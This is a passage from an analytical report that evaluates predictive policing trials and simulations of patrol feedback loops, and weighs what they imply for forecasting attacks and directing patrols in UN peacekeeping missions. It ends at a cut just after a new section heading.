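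The researchers measured accuracy in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol, since a patrol that prevents a crime makes a correct forecast look wrong. In Kent, England, police did not use the model's or the analyst's boxes to direct patrols. Over 58 days in early 2013, the model's boxes contained 9.8 per cent of the crimes in Maidstone, and the analyst's contained 6.8 per cent. In Sevenoaks the figures were 6.8 and 4.0 per cent. Random boxes would have contained about 0.1 per cent. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on the 117 days when officers had the other method's map. The model's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crimes and the analyst's 2.1 per cent, while random boxes would have contained 1.0 per cent.

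The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on their maps and mostly put boxes where crimes had just happened. Only 27 per cent of the Southwest analyst's boxes appeared again the next day and 3 per cent after 30 days, compared with 97 and 62 per cent of the model's. Much of the model's advantage therefore probably came from staying with places that have a lot of crime all year. Counting the crimes in each box over the previous year would do that too, but the only crime counts the trial compared with the model covered the previous three and seven days. Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier work on homicide in which a statistical model beat long-term counts.

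The researchers ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 to find out whether the forecasts reduced crime. The trial covered a combined 510 days across the three divisions. Each day, officers received either the model's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers could choose their tactics but were told to spend spare time in the boxes and to log when they entered and left.

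They followed both maps to a similar extent. On an average day, officers in a division spent 617 minutes in the model's boxes or 552 minutes in the analyst's, and a stop lasted about 20 minutes. The researchers then related these minutes to the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in the whole division:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of crimes in division $j$ on day $i$, $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, and $\mu_j$ is the expected number of crimes if they spent none. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the change in crimes for each extra minute of patrol with map type $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. With the model's map, $\beta$ was −0.00098, or about one crime fewer for every 17 hours of patrol. At average patrol levels, this is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise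 have had about 58, a reduction of 7.4 per cent. With the analysts' maps, $\beta$ was −0.00047, which could be due to chance.

The 7.4 per cent reduction for patrols that used the model is relative to having no directed patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, instead describes it as relative to patrols that used the analysts' maps. The evidence that the model outperformed the analysts is much weaker. Their two coefficients differ by 0.00051, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.00067 if the two estimates are independent, so chance could easily produce a difference this large.

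The raw counts show no clear advantage either. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the model's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the average was 8.7 crimes a day with the model's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. But the two coefficients imply an advantage of only about a third of a crime a day in each division, which is too small to detect from the counts in such a short trial.

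The 7.4 per cent figure is open to doubt. The trial randomly assigned the map officers used, but not the time they spent in the boxes. That depended on how many calls they had to answer, and there are presumably fewer calls on days with less crime. Some of the link between more patrol time and less crime may therefore exist because officers have more time to patrol on quiet days.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

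Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, used the same trial to test whether the model changed whom the police arrested. They compared arrests on days when police used the model's map with arrests on days when they used the analyst's, and found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests from each racial or ethnic group. Police made more arrests at the locations the model picked, but the number was no higher after adjusting for the higher crime rate there.

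This is reasonable evidence that replacing an analyst with the model did not quickly change the racial make-up of arrests. It does not show that arrests were fair with either map, because the comparison would still show no difference if both maps sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods more often than crime there justified.

Semsar and colleagues point out that the test also did not examine where police concentrate after a force has used such a model for a long time. The trial could not have shown this, because the model learned from the previous 365 days of crime reports and the trials in Foothill and North Hollywood each lasted less than six months. Even on the last day, more than half of the model's data came from before the trial. On about half of the trial days, officers had been following the analyst's map instead of the model's. If the model's patrols were producing records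 that would attract more patrols, the effect would have had little time to build up, and the analyst's days would have diluted it. The model forecast burglary and car crime, which the police mostly learn about from victims. Feedback is a greater danger for offences that police discover themselves, such as the drug offences in Oakland.

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model and tested it for 29 weeks in 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the research organisation RAND evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The police grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecasts. All six had overtime money for extra operations against burglary and theft. Officers in the control districts went where crimes had recently clustered, while officers in the other three went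 where the model had marked squares about 120 metres on a side. The trial therefore tested whether a forecast is more useful than a map of recent crimes, which most forces already have.

The model had seven predictors, including recent property crime, vandalism, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. When the police checked it against the second half of 2011, the marked squares contained 48 per cent of property crimes. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.7 per cent in Los Angeles, because the forecasts covered a whole month instead of one shift, and any method will capture more crime if it marks more of the map.

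The model's probabilities were also much too high. It gave squares in the top category at least a 60 per cent chance of a crime within the month, but the actual rate was 25 per cent. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's researchers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were.

Officers received the forecasts as planned, but commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on how to use them. In two districts under the same command, officers worked in pairs and did not have to answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, checked for warrants and asked about local burglaries. In the third, officers patrolled alone, still answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Officers across the three districts put in about 1,200 hours a month from June to August, and about 400 a month after that. RAND's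 interviewees blamed the drop on holidays, illness, more attractive overtime elsewhere and, in the third district, a shortage of cars with air conditioning.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 incidents in each district that used forecasts and by about 24 in each control district. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so the trial provides no evidence that the forecasts reduced crime. It does not rule out a useful effect either, because RAND calculated that such a small trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 per cent or more. The control districts also used more officer hours, 5,999 against 5,233, which would have made the forecasts look less effective.

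During the first four months, property crime in the two districts with the more intensive patrols fell by 35 per cent relative to their controls. RAND considers this worth further testing but warns against drawing strong conclusions, because the comparisons were exploratory and crime in the two groups had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. If the fall was real, the extra hours and the different tactics are as plausible an explanation as the forecasts.

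### Philadelphia

Shreveport's commanders never agreed on what officers should do in a marked square. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested three possible answers. They used HunchLab, a commercial program that combines past crimes with information such as housing density, nearby bus stops and the time of day. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five:

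- **Awareness:** officers heard at roll-call which squares the software had marked and were asked to pay attention to them when they could.
- **Marked car:** officers also had this information, and one marked police car patrolled the squares for the whole shift.
- **Unmarked car:** the arrangement was the same, but the car was unmarked and its officers often wore plain clothes.
- **Control:** officers worked as usual, without access to the forecasts.

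The first phase covered property crime during the day in the summer of 2015. After a new random draw, the second phase covered violent crime in the evening and at night from November 2015 to January 2016.

For the trial, HunchLab had to mark three squares, each about 150 metres wide, in every district, even those with little crime. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had got bored of returning to the same places. Both made the forecasts less accurate. The cars had to drive through neighbouring streets, so the researchers counted crimes in the marked squares and the squares touching them.

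In the control districts, these target areas covered 6.8 per cent of the ground on average and contained 13.9 per cent of property crimes, about twice as many as an even spread would give. Often, no choice of target area could have been correct because the district had no crime of the type being predicted. Control districts had no property crime on about 40 per cent of the daytime shifts and no violent crime on about 70 per cent of the later shifts.

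Philadelphia's police cars had no location tracking, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. At least half of the cars were in the target squares for only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Officers sometimes left to make an arrest or help colleagues, and some cars broke down. The researchers rode only in cars assigned to the squares, so these observations do not show whether officers in the awareness districts visited the squares at all.

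Target areas in the marked-car districts had 31 per cent fewer property crimes than target areas in the control districts, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 73 per cent fewer to 78 per cent more. Crime also appeared lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, the opposite of what would happen if thieves simply waited for them to go. The awareness and unmarked-car districts had slightly more property crime than the controls, a difference well within the range of chance.

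Violent crime was too rare for a useful test. The target areas in all five control districts had a combined total of 24 violent crimes in three months. The estimates for the other groups were 4 to 56 per cent higher, and Ratcliffe and colleagues found no theoretical explanation for an increase. CrimeSolutions concluded that the evidence overall suggests the experiment did not have its intended effects on crime.

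Even a clear fall in crime would have been only weak evidence that forecasting helped, because no group had a marked car patrolling squares that an analyst had chosen. If the marked cars reduced theft, they might have worked equally well on other streets with a history of theft.

### Ordinary use in Plainfield

Predictive policing software may perform differently outside research trials. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined forecasts that Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Reporters Sankin and Mattu compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the department's crime reports. They used only forecasts for places that the police had not patrolled, so patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes.

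In Plainfield, fewer than 100 forecasts, or less than half of one per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries, according to a summary in ArnoldIT's *Predictive Analytics and Law Enforcement* (2023), which also reports that the police hardly used the software. Al-Sibai's *Study Finds That Police “Crime Predicting” AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes* reports that Plainfield was the only one of 38 police departments willing to provide the data, so it may not be typical.

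These figures are not directly comparable with those from Los Angeles, because Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that occurred inside the boxes, while The Markup reported the share of forecasts that came true. In the accuracy test in Southwest Los Angeles, the model picked about 4,700 boxes, and 46 crimes occurred in them. The model captured twice as much crime as the analyst, but at most about 1 per cent of its forecasts came true. The analyst's figure was about 0.4 per cent.

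When boxes are small and shifts are short, almost every forecast will be wrong, whichever method produces it. The Plainfield result would be more informative if it were compared with the success rate of boxes picked by an analyst or at random. It does show that officers can expect more than 200 forecasts for every one that comes true, which may be one reason they lost interest.

### From cities to conflict zones

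A peacekeeping mission could check compliance more easily than the Philadelphia researchers did, because its staff can already follow patrols in real time on the UN's Unite Aware platform. The mission could also store each forecast and later compare it with recorded attacks, although gaps in the record would affect the result. The awareness districts in the Philadelphia trial had no detectable fall in crime, which gives some reason to doubt that merely showing commanders a new map layer would help. But the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

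Measuring the effect of patrols on attacks against civilians would be much harder, because these attacks are rarer than thefts. Suppose a mission identifies 40 grid cells, each with a 5 per cent chance of an attack in any given week, and randomly chooses 20 of them for extra patrols. If the patrols prevent 30 per cent of attacks, the mission should expect about 0.7 attacks a week in the patrolled cells and one a week in the others. After 12 weeks, the expected totals are 8.4 and 12, a gap that chance could easily produce. The trial would have to last about 148 weeks, or nearly three years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would take even longer if attacks came in clusters. Over that time, the armed groups and the mission's deployment would probably change.

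The accuracy found in cities may not carry over to conflict zones either. The self-exciting model assumes that one crime leads to others nearby, and some militias may return to villages they have looted. But an armed group may attack because it has lost a battle elsewhere or wants to punish a village for helping its enemies, and a list of earlier attacks on that village would not show either reason.

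Patrols in conflict zones are also fewer and slower. In Los Angeles, officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box and could fit in a visit between calls. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a police visit lasts for about two hours. If the same were true of peacekeepers, a weekly visit would protect a village for only a small part of the week. A forecast for the next 12 hours would be of little use to troops who need a day to reach the area.

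A forecast that is updated less often might still help. Most of the boxes the model flagged in Los Angeles stayed the same for a month, and Shreveport's police found that updating their forecasts more than once a month added little. But the places in danger can change faster in a war.

The biggest difference between policing and conflict zones is how attackers respond. Mohler and colleagues describe an offender who sees a police officer by chance and lies low for a few hours. An armed group can post lookouts on the few passable roads, learn the patrol's routine and attack once the troops are too far away to return in time. Even in Philadelphia, officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, because the same models kept driving the same few streets. An armed group with enough fighters can also attack the patrol itself, and commanders have to consider this before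 sending a few soldiers to the village with the highest forecast risk.

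## How patrols distort the data that direct them

A trial of a few months cannot show what happens when a police force keeps retraining its software on records that its own patrols helped produce. Researchers have studied this mainly with mathematical models and simulations, which point to two opposite distortions. In runaway feedback, the incidents that patrols discover draw more patrols to the same places, whatever the true rate of violence. In deterrence feedback, patrols prevent attacks, so the records show fewer incidents and the patrols leave.

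### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain runaway feedback with an urn model from probability theory. Suppose a police force has one patrol and two districts. The urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district, in proportion to the districts' recorded incidents. Each day the police draw a ball, send the patrol to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of incidents.

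Even if the two districts are equally dangerous, their shares of the patrols do not tend towards half and half, because only the district that the patrol visits can gain a ball. The shares eventually settle at a value that depends on luck and on the starting record. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 15 balls for one district and 10 for the other, the first will on average end up with 60 per cent of the patrols. An imbalance in the old records can therefore last indefinitely.

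Now suppose that a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident on each visit to A and an 11 per cent chance on each visit to B. A then deserves 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6 per cent. If $x$ is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x + 0.11\,(1-x)}$$

When the urn is evenly split, this comes to 47.6 per cent, which is the right answer. But the new balls pull A's share of the urn below half, so A gets fewer visits and an even smaller share of the next balls. The fraction is smaller than $x$ for every value of $x$ between 0 and 1, so A's share of the urn keeps falling, and in the limit every patrol goes to B.

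Patrols approach that limit very slowly when the risks are so similar. For A's share to fall from a half to a quarter, the number of incidents on record in B would have to grow about 177,000-fold, an increase no mission will reach. If the risk in B were 20 per cent instead of 11, a ninefold increase would be enough. Software that drops old records also drifts faster, because new incidents make up more of its data. For a mission, the practical danger is more that an unfair starting record will persist and a moderate difference in risk will grow into a large difference in protection than that a one-point difference will empty a district of patrols.

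### When residents also report incidents

Residents can report an incident whether or not a patrol is there, and this limits the feedback. Ensign and colleagues give reported incidents a weight $w_r$ and discovered incidents a weight $w_d$, with the two adding up to 1. The shares settle when A's share of new balls equals its share of the balls already in the urn:

$$x = \frac{w_d d_A x + w_r r_A}{w_d d_A x + w_d d_B (1-x) + w_r (r_A + r_B)}$$

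Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the rates at which a visiting patrol discovers incidents, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rates at which residents report them. To solve for $x$, write $g = w_d (d_B - d_A)$ for the weighted gap between the discovery rates, $h = w_r (r_A + r_B)$ for the weighted total of reports, and $m = w_r r_A$ for A's part of that total. A's long-run share of patrols is then

$$x^* = \frac{2m}{g + h + \sqrt{(g + h)^2 - 4gm}}$$

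If both the discovery rate and the reporting rate are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the formula gives these shares:

| Weight of reported incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| All of it | 47.6% (the fair share) |
| One half | 46.4% |
| One tenth | 37.6% |
| One hundredth | 9.0% |
| None | 0% |

Even a modest weight on reports keeps A from losing all its patrols, but A still gets fewer than its rate warrants. The shortfall grows as the gap between the districts' rates widens. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent and equal weights, A should get 33.3 per cent of the patrols but gets 26.8 per cent.

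This is fairly reassuring for massacres that survivors can report, but much less so for looting, illegal roadblocks and harassment, which a mission may learn about only when its patrols come across them. The formula also assumes that reports do not depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they would be in practice. The assumption is especially doubtful for a peacekeeping mission, because patrols visit villages partly to ask people what has happened. If a villager tells a patrol about a robbery and would not have told anyone else, the mission may log the incident as reported, even though it affects feedback in the same way as one the patrol discovered.

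### Oakland again

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on the drug-crime data that Lum and Isaac had compiled for Oakland. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with the second-highest area (379) and a randomly chosen area (7). Estimated drug use differed far less, at about 3.7 incidents a day in the first area, 2.8 in the second and 2.4 in the random one. So the random area had about 1 per cent as many records as the first but 64 per cent as much estimated drug use.

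They ran a 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day because PredPol, too, uses only a limited period of past data. When only discovered incidents counted, the busiest area ended up with all the patrols in both comparisons. It should have received 56.7 per cent against the second area and 61.0 per cent against the random one. When reported and discovered incidents counted equally, the error was much smaller. The formula above gives the busiest area about 60 and 66 per cent of patrols in the two comparisons.

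To check that the urn model was not the cause, Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with PredPol's published algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 simulated years, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value, even with many reported incidents in the data. The simulation was milder than usual police practice in that it chose between the two areas at random, in proportion to their predicted crime. Police forces normally send officers to the places with the highest predictions, so an area that always ranks just below the cut-off gets no visits.

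### Correcting for where the patrols went

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to count each discovered incident less, the more often patrols visit the place. If the patrol goes to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on 10 per cent, the police should keep a random 10 per cent of the incidents they discover in A and 90 per cent of those they discover in B. In general, the expected number of balls added each day becomes

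$$\text{A: } x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the discovery rates per visit. Both expressions contain $x(1-x)$, so the new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$ however the patrols are split, and the urn settles at the fair shares. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give extra weight to people whom they were unlikely to interview. Reported incidents need no such discount.

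In the Oakland simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right shares, although PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could apply it to a commercial product without access to the code. To use the correction, a mission would need to record how it learned of each incident and how often its patrols had been to the area.

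The correction removes only the error that comes from the number of visits. It recovers the ratio of discovery rates, which is useful only if patrols are equally good at discovering incidents everywhere. If villagers in one district hide their losses from a patrol that arrives with the army, that district will still look safer than it is. The correction also does not adjust incidents that residents report. In the earlier example, a remote district ranked below a less violent one near the capital because fewer of its attacks were recorded. If all those records came from residents, the correction would not change the ranking. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when records do not follow true crime rates.

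Weighting the discoveries fails completely in a place that patrols never visit, because no weight can turn zero discoveries into an estimate. Rare visits produce data slowly. If a patrol goes to a district one day in 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident each time, the mission will discover about one incident there in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. To learn about such places, a mission has to send patrols there on purpose, which it cannot do where the government has closed the road.

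### The Baltimore simulation

The urn model has two districts whose risk never changes. The simulation of Baltimore by Semsar and colleagues is closer to practice because it uses a whole city's crime records, which shift from month to month. Unlike the Oakland work, it also compares PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police map recorded crimes and go where they are densest. It includes two versions of hot-spot policing, one using the previous month of crimes and the other going back a year or more.

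All three methods began on 1 January 2019 with a complete record of earlier crimes and ran for 300 days. Each day the program placed officers in neighbourhoods and then decided at random which of that day's actual crimes they detected. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75 per cent chance and three had an 87.5 per cent chance. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's allocation. The eight settings came from combining three choices:

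- 40 or 400 officers
- all crimes or only aggravated assaults
- only detected crimes in the data, or also a random 40 per cent of all crimes to represent residents' reports

The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

Ordinary hot-spot policing showed the same fault as the predictive software. Officers became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer map. Averaged over the whole period, PredPol did best on most measures. Its officers detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and were the most evenly distributed in six. But its lead shrank, and by the last day officers using the longer map detected the most crime in six settings.

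The longer map probably drifted more slowly because the complete records from before the simulation stayed in its data and counted as much as new ones. The one-month map lost those records within weeks, and PredPol gives recent crimes more weight. If a mission chooses to base its forecasts on long records, patrols will distort them more slowly, but the forecasts will also take longer to reflect an armed group's move.

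The racial pattern depended on which crimes the data included. With all crimes, the allocation in most settings drifted towards White neighbourhoods, but with only aggravated assaults, PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, the places that PredPol most often over-policed (gave a larger share of officers than their share of crime) were mostly White neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton. With assaults, they were the downtown area and several Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

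In some settings the racial gap narrowed, but only where patrols drifted away from the group that had more police at the start. Semsar and colleagues think the gap might have reopened in the other direction if the simulation had run longer. Feedback therefore doesn't always favour the same racial group, and a mission could change which community its patrols favour just by deciding whether to count looting as an incident.

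In the simulation, residents reported 40 per cent of crimes in every neighbourhood, so it left out the uneven reporting found in Bogotá. Police never deterred any crime, so it could show runaway feedback but not deterrence feedback. Because the simulation was not also run with residents' reports as the only data, it is hard to tell how much of the drift came from the patrols and how much from changes in crime between January and October.

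### Is the model or the data to blame?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of predictive policing model can create feedback even when the records are unbiased, though critics usually blame biased ones. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another, and ran PredPol's algorithm on the recorded crimes. A crime had about a 30 per cent chance of being recorded without any special police attention, and a higher chance in cells where the forecast was higher. Within ten days, the recorded crimes had separated into heavily policed hot spots and neglected areas, and the separation was still growing after 48 days.

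This happened because some cells had, by chance, a few more crimes than usual. The forecast for them rose, police recorded a larger share of the crime there, and the forecast rose again. The self-exciting model is prone to this because the extra records from patrols look just like the clusters of crime it is designed to find.

But the effect disappeared in a small test where patrols added no records. PredPol then correctly treated the random crimes as background. The effect also disappeared when more crimes entered the record regardless of patrols and patrols added only a few. Semsar and colleagues object that these results do not show that the model is at fault, since removing the patrols' records changed the data but not the model. They also suggest that hot spots may appear because there are too few police to cover every area.

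The old records influence which places draw more patrols, and the model affects how fast the gap grows, but neither produces runaway feedback unless patrols add records that the software counts like any others. In Baltimore, different methods gave different results with the same data, and PredPol's results reversed direction when the data changed. Neither buying a different model nor cleaning the historical records once before the system starts would therefore be enough to prevent runaway feedback.

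Chapman and colleagues also tried a version, based on English police data, with far fewer crimes per cell, which is closer to conditions in a conflict zone. Feedback was weaker, but the recorded crimes also bore little relation to the true ones. They regard this result as inconclusive, though it suggests that where incidents are rare, chance may distort a forecast more than feedback does.

### When patrols prevent attacks

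In all these models, patrols only observe. But peacekeepers patrol to prevent attacks, and if they succeed, the record can mislead in the opposite direction. In an invented example, two districts would suffer 10 and 6 attacks a month without patrols. The mission has one patrol, which it sends each month to the district that had more recorded attacks the month before.

Suppose the patrol prevents 60 per cent of attacks in the district where it is stationed, and every attack is recorded. With the patrol in the worse district, attacks there fall from 10 to 4 a month, while the quieter district has 6. The mission therefore moves the patrol to the quieter district. Attacks there fall to 2.4, those in the worse district return to 10, and the patrol moves back. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the two districts together suffer 10 attacks in one month and 12.4 in the next, an average of 11.2.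 If the patrol had stayed in the worse district, they would have suffered 10 a month.

Using more history helps but does not solve the problem. If the mission compares average attacks over all past months, the patrol ends up spending about 79 per cent of its time in the worse district, and attacks average 10.5 a month.

Suppose instead that the patrol prevents only 20 per cent of attacks, and that 90 per cent of attacks enter the record where there is a patrol and 30 per cent where there is none. If the patrol starts in the quieter district, 4.8 attacks happen there and about 4.3 enter the record. The worse district suffers 10 attacks, of which only 3 enter the record, so the patrol never leaves the quieter district. The two districts suffer 14.8 attacks a month, compared with 14 if the patrol had started in the worse one. This is runaway feedback again, even though the patrol prevents some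 attacks.

Both outcomes follow from one quantity. Let $e$ be the share of attacks that a patrol prevents, and let $q$ and $p$ be the shares of attacks that enter the record with and without a patrol. A patrol then multiplies the number of recorded attacks in a district by

$$k = (1-e)\,\frac{q}{p}$$

If the worse district would have $W$ attacks without a patrol and the quieter one $Q$, the outcome is:

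- **$k < Q/W$:** the patrol leaves whichever district it is in, so it alternates.
- **$Q/W < k < W/Q$:** the patrol goes to the worse district and stays there.
- **$k > W/Q$:** the patrol stays wherever it starts.

In the example, the limits are 0.6 and about 1.67. The patrol that alternated had a $k$ of 0.4, and the one that never left had a $k$ of 2.4.

Better recording can therefore make the allocation worse. Suppose that a patrol prevents 60 per cent of attacks, and that the mission records 90 per cent of the attacks that occur where the patrol is present and 30 per cent where it is absent. The two distortions partly cancel, $k$ is 1.2, and the patrol settles in the right district. If the mission then builds an alert network that records every attack, $k$ falls to 0.4 and the patrol starts to alternate between districts. Complete records remove the discovery bias, but they also show the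 full drop in attacks where the patrol is present. Unless the mission allows for the patrol's effect, it will treat that drop as a reason to move the patrol elsewhere.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose adjusts for how often patrols visit, but not for the attacks they prevent, which never appear in the data. If patrols prevent the same share of attacks everywhere, the ranking of districts stays correct. But if they are more effective in some districts, those districts will look too safe and lose patrols to places where patrols do less good.

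### Telling a protected place from a safe one

Wildlife rangers face an extreme form of this problem. The victims of poaching cannot report it, so nearly all data on it come from the patrols meant to deter it. Park managers often plot the number of offences found per unit of patrolling against the amount of patrolling, and take a downward slope as a sign of deterrence. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, tested this method on simulated parks where they knew whether patrols deterred poachers.

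Plotting offences found per unit of patrolling against the amount of patrolling was an unreliable test of deterrence. Patrolling and poaching may both rise or fall over the years for unrelated reasons, which can create a slope when there is no deterrence or hide the slope that deterrence produces. Plotting the change in offences found per unit of patrolling against the change in patrolling worked much better. The slope was clearly negative when patrols deterred poachers and close to zero when they did not, even when other causes changed poaching by more than the patrols did. However, this second method requires the manager to know roughly how long poachers take to respond to patrols. When Dobson and colleagues made that delay uncertain, the average slope was still in the right direction, but the data points were so scattered that the pattern would be hard to see.

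A mission could make the same plot from its patrol logs, but should expect a less clear answer. In the simulation, the amount of patrolling did not depend on poaching. Commanders send more patrols when they expect trouble, so patrols and attacks may rise together even if patrols are preventing some attacks. The simulation also treated each park as a single area, so it could not show whether poachers had moved elsewhere.

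### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their opening examples is a crime forecast that directs police, who may then deter the crime. They showed that when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced, the forecasts settle if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data and certain other technical conditions hold. Otherwise they may never settle.

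Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a version simple enough to work by hand. Leaving out an optional term that damps the forecasts, each new forecast is

$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t$$

Here $s$ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast, and $\beta$ is the effect of the previous forecast. A positive $\beta$ makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling, as in runaway feedback, and a negative one makes them partly self-defeating, as in deterrence feedback. The forecasts settle at $s/(1-\beta)$ if $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1.

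Suppose that a district would suffer 10 attacks a month without patrols, and that the mission sends enough patrols to prevent half an attack for every attack forecast, so $\beta$ is −0.5. A forecast of 10 leads to 5 attacks, so the next forecast is 5. The mission then sends fewer patrols, and 7.5 attacks follow. The next forecasts are 7.5 and 6.25, and they settle at about 6.7. If the patrols prevented one attack for every attack forecast, $\beta$ would be −1 and the forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

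Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found the same two outcomes in a more general model designed with medicine in mind. When doctors act on a risk score and statisticians then refit it to the new patients, the scores either settle at a balance point, where they predict the risk that results from acting on them, or swing between two values. They swing if, near the balance point, a small rise in the score lowers the actual risk by at least as much. Liley and colleagues compare the problem to influenza, where widespread vaccination in response to a high risk may make the risk in later years look so low that vaccination seems unnecessary. They also show that a better method of fitting the score can perform worse once people act on the score.

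A forecast that has settled may be accurate and still mislead. In the example with 6.7 attacks, the forecast is exactly right each month, so comparing it with the record would reveal no error. But it predicts attacks with patrols in place, and without them there would be 10. The ranking of districts can also be wrong. If a district would have 10 attacks without patrols and has a $\beta$ of −0.8, its forecast settles at about 5.6. If another would have 7 and has a $\beta$ of −0.2, its forecast settles at about 5.8, so it ranks as more dangerous.

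Theorists distinguish a stable forecast, which retraining would leave unchanged, from an optimal one, which has the smallest possible error on the data it brings about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecast can be either without being the other. A mission has a different goal, which is to reduce attacks. The survey describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the prediction is wrong. Similarly, a mission that judged its software by how many predicted attacks took place would penalise it whenever patrols prevented them.

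In Hardt's model, the underlying danger can be calculated from the forecasts. In the example, the forecasts of 10, 5 and 7.5 changed by −5 and then by +2.5. The ratio of the second change to the first gives a $\beta$ of −0.5, so $s$ is 10. Three forecasts are therefore enough in theory, but only if chance plays no part and both $s$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Hardt shows that the calculation fails if either changes between rounds. In a war, both probably would, and monthly counts of attacks are small enough for random variation to hide the pattern.

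Hardt also assumes that the forecasts don't cause any type of case to disappear from the data. That assumption fails when patrols stop visiting a village and nobody reports from it. Results showing that retraining settles down therefore can't be relied on for the places a mission knows least about.

### After peacekeepers leave

Deterrence feedback could do the most harm when a mission decides which bases to close, because reopening a base is harder than resuming a patrol. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) offers some evidence on what happens after a base closes. Zeng combined maps of UN deployments in Africa from 1994 to 2020 with public data on deadly violence, in grid cells about 55 km across, and compared cells that received peacekeepers with cells that did not.

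In the year peacekeepers arrived, the probability of any deadly violence in a cell fell by about 10 percentage points relative to the comparison cells, and after ten years it was about 20 points lower. Deaths appeared to fall by about 15 per cent in the first year, although that estimate could be due to chance. Eight to ten years after the peacekeepers arrived, deaths were significantly higher than expected from the comparison cells. Zeng attributes this rise largely to the withdrawal of peacekeepers, who had left many of the cells by then. Among cells with a single deployment, 63 per cent had peacekeepers for less than five years.

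Deterrence feedback would produce this pattern if missions left places that seemed calm because peacekeepers were there. But Zeng's data record where peacekeepers were but not why they left. Missions also withdraw when money runs out or the host government tells them to go, as in Mali. Peacekeepers may leave a place partly because violence there is getting worse. Zeng acknowledges that conditions in the conflict often influence the decision to leave.

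Peacekeepers left and later returned in 80 of the 516 cells that ever had them, after an average absence of about five years. This resembles a much slower version of the alternating patrol in the example, but most of the returns probably have a simpler explanation. More than half of the 80 cells were in the DRC and Liberia, where the UN set up new missions as civil wars continued or resumed.

Zeng's study was not designed to detect either kind of feedback. It used public event data rather than a mission's own records, and it did not follow individual patrols. If peacekeepers help news of killings get out, some deaths after they leave will be missing from those data, and deaths may have risen more than Zeng measured.

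## Whether police patrols move crime

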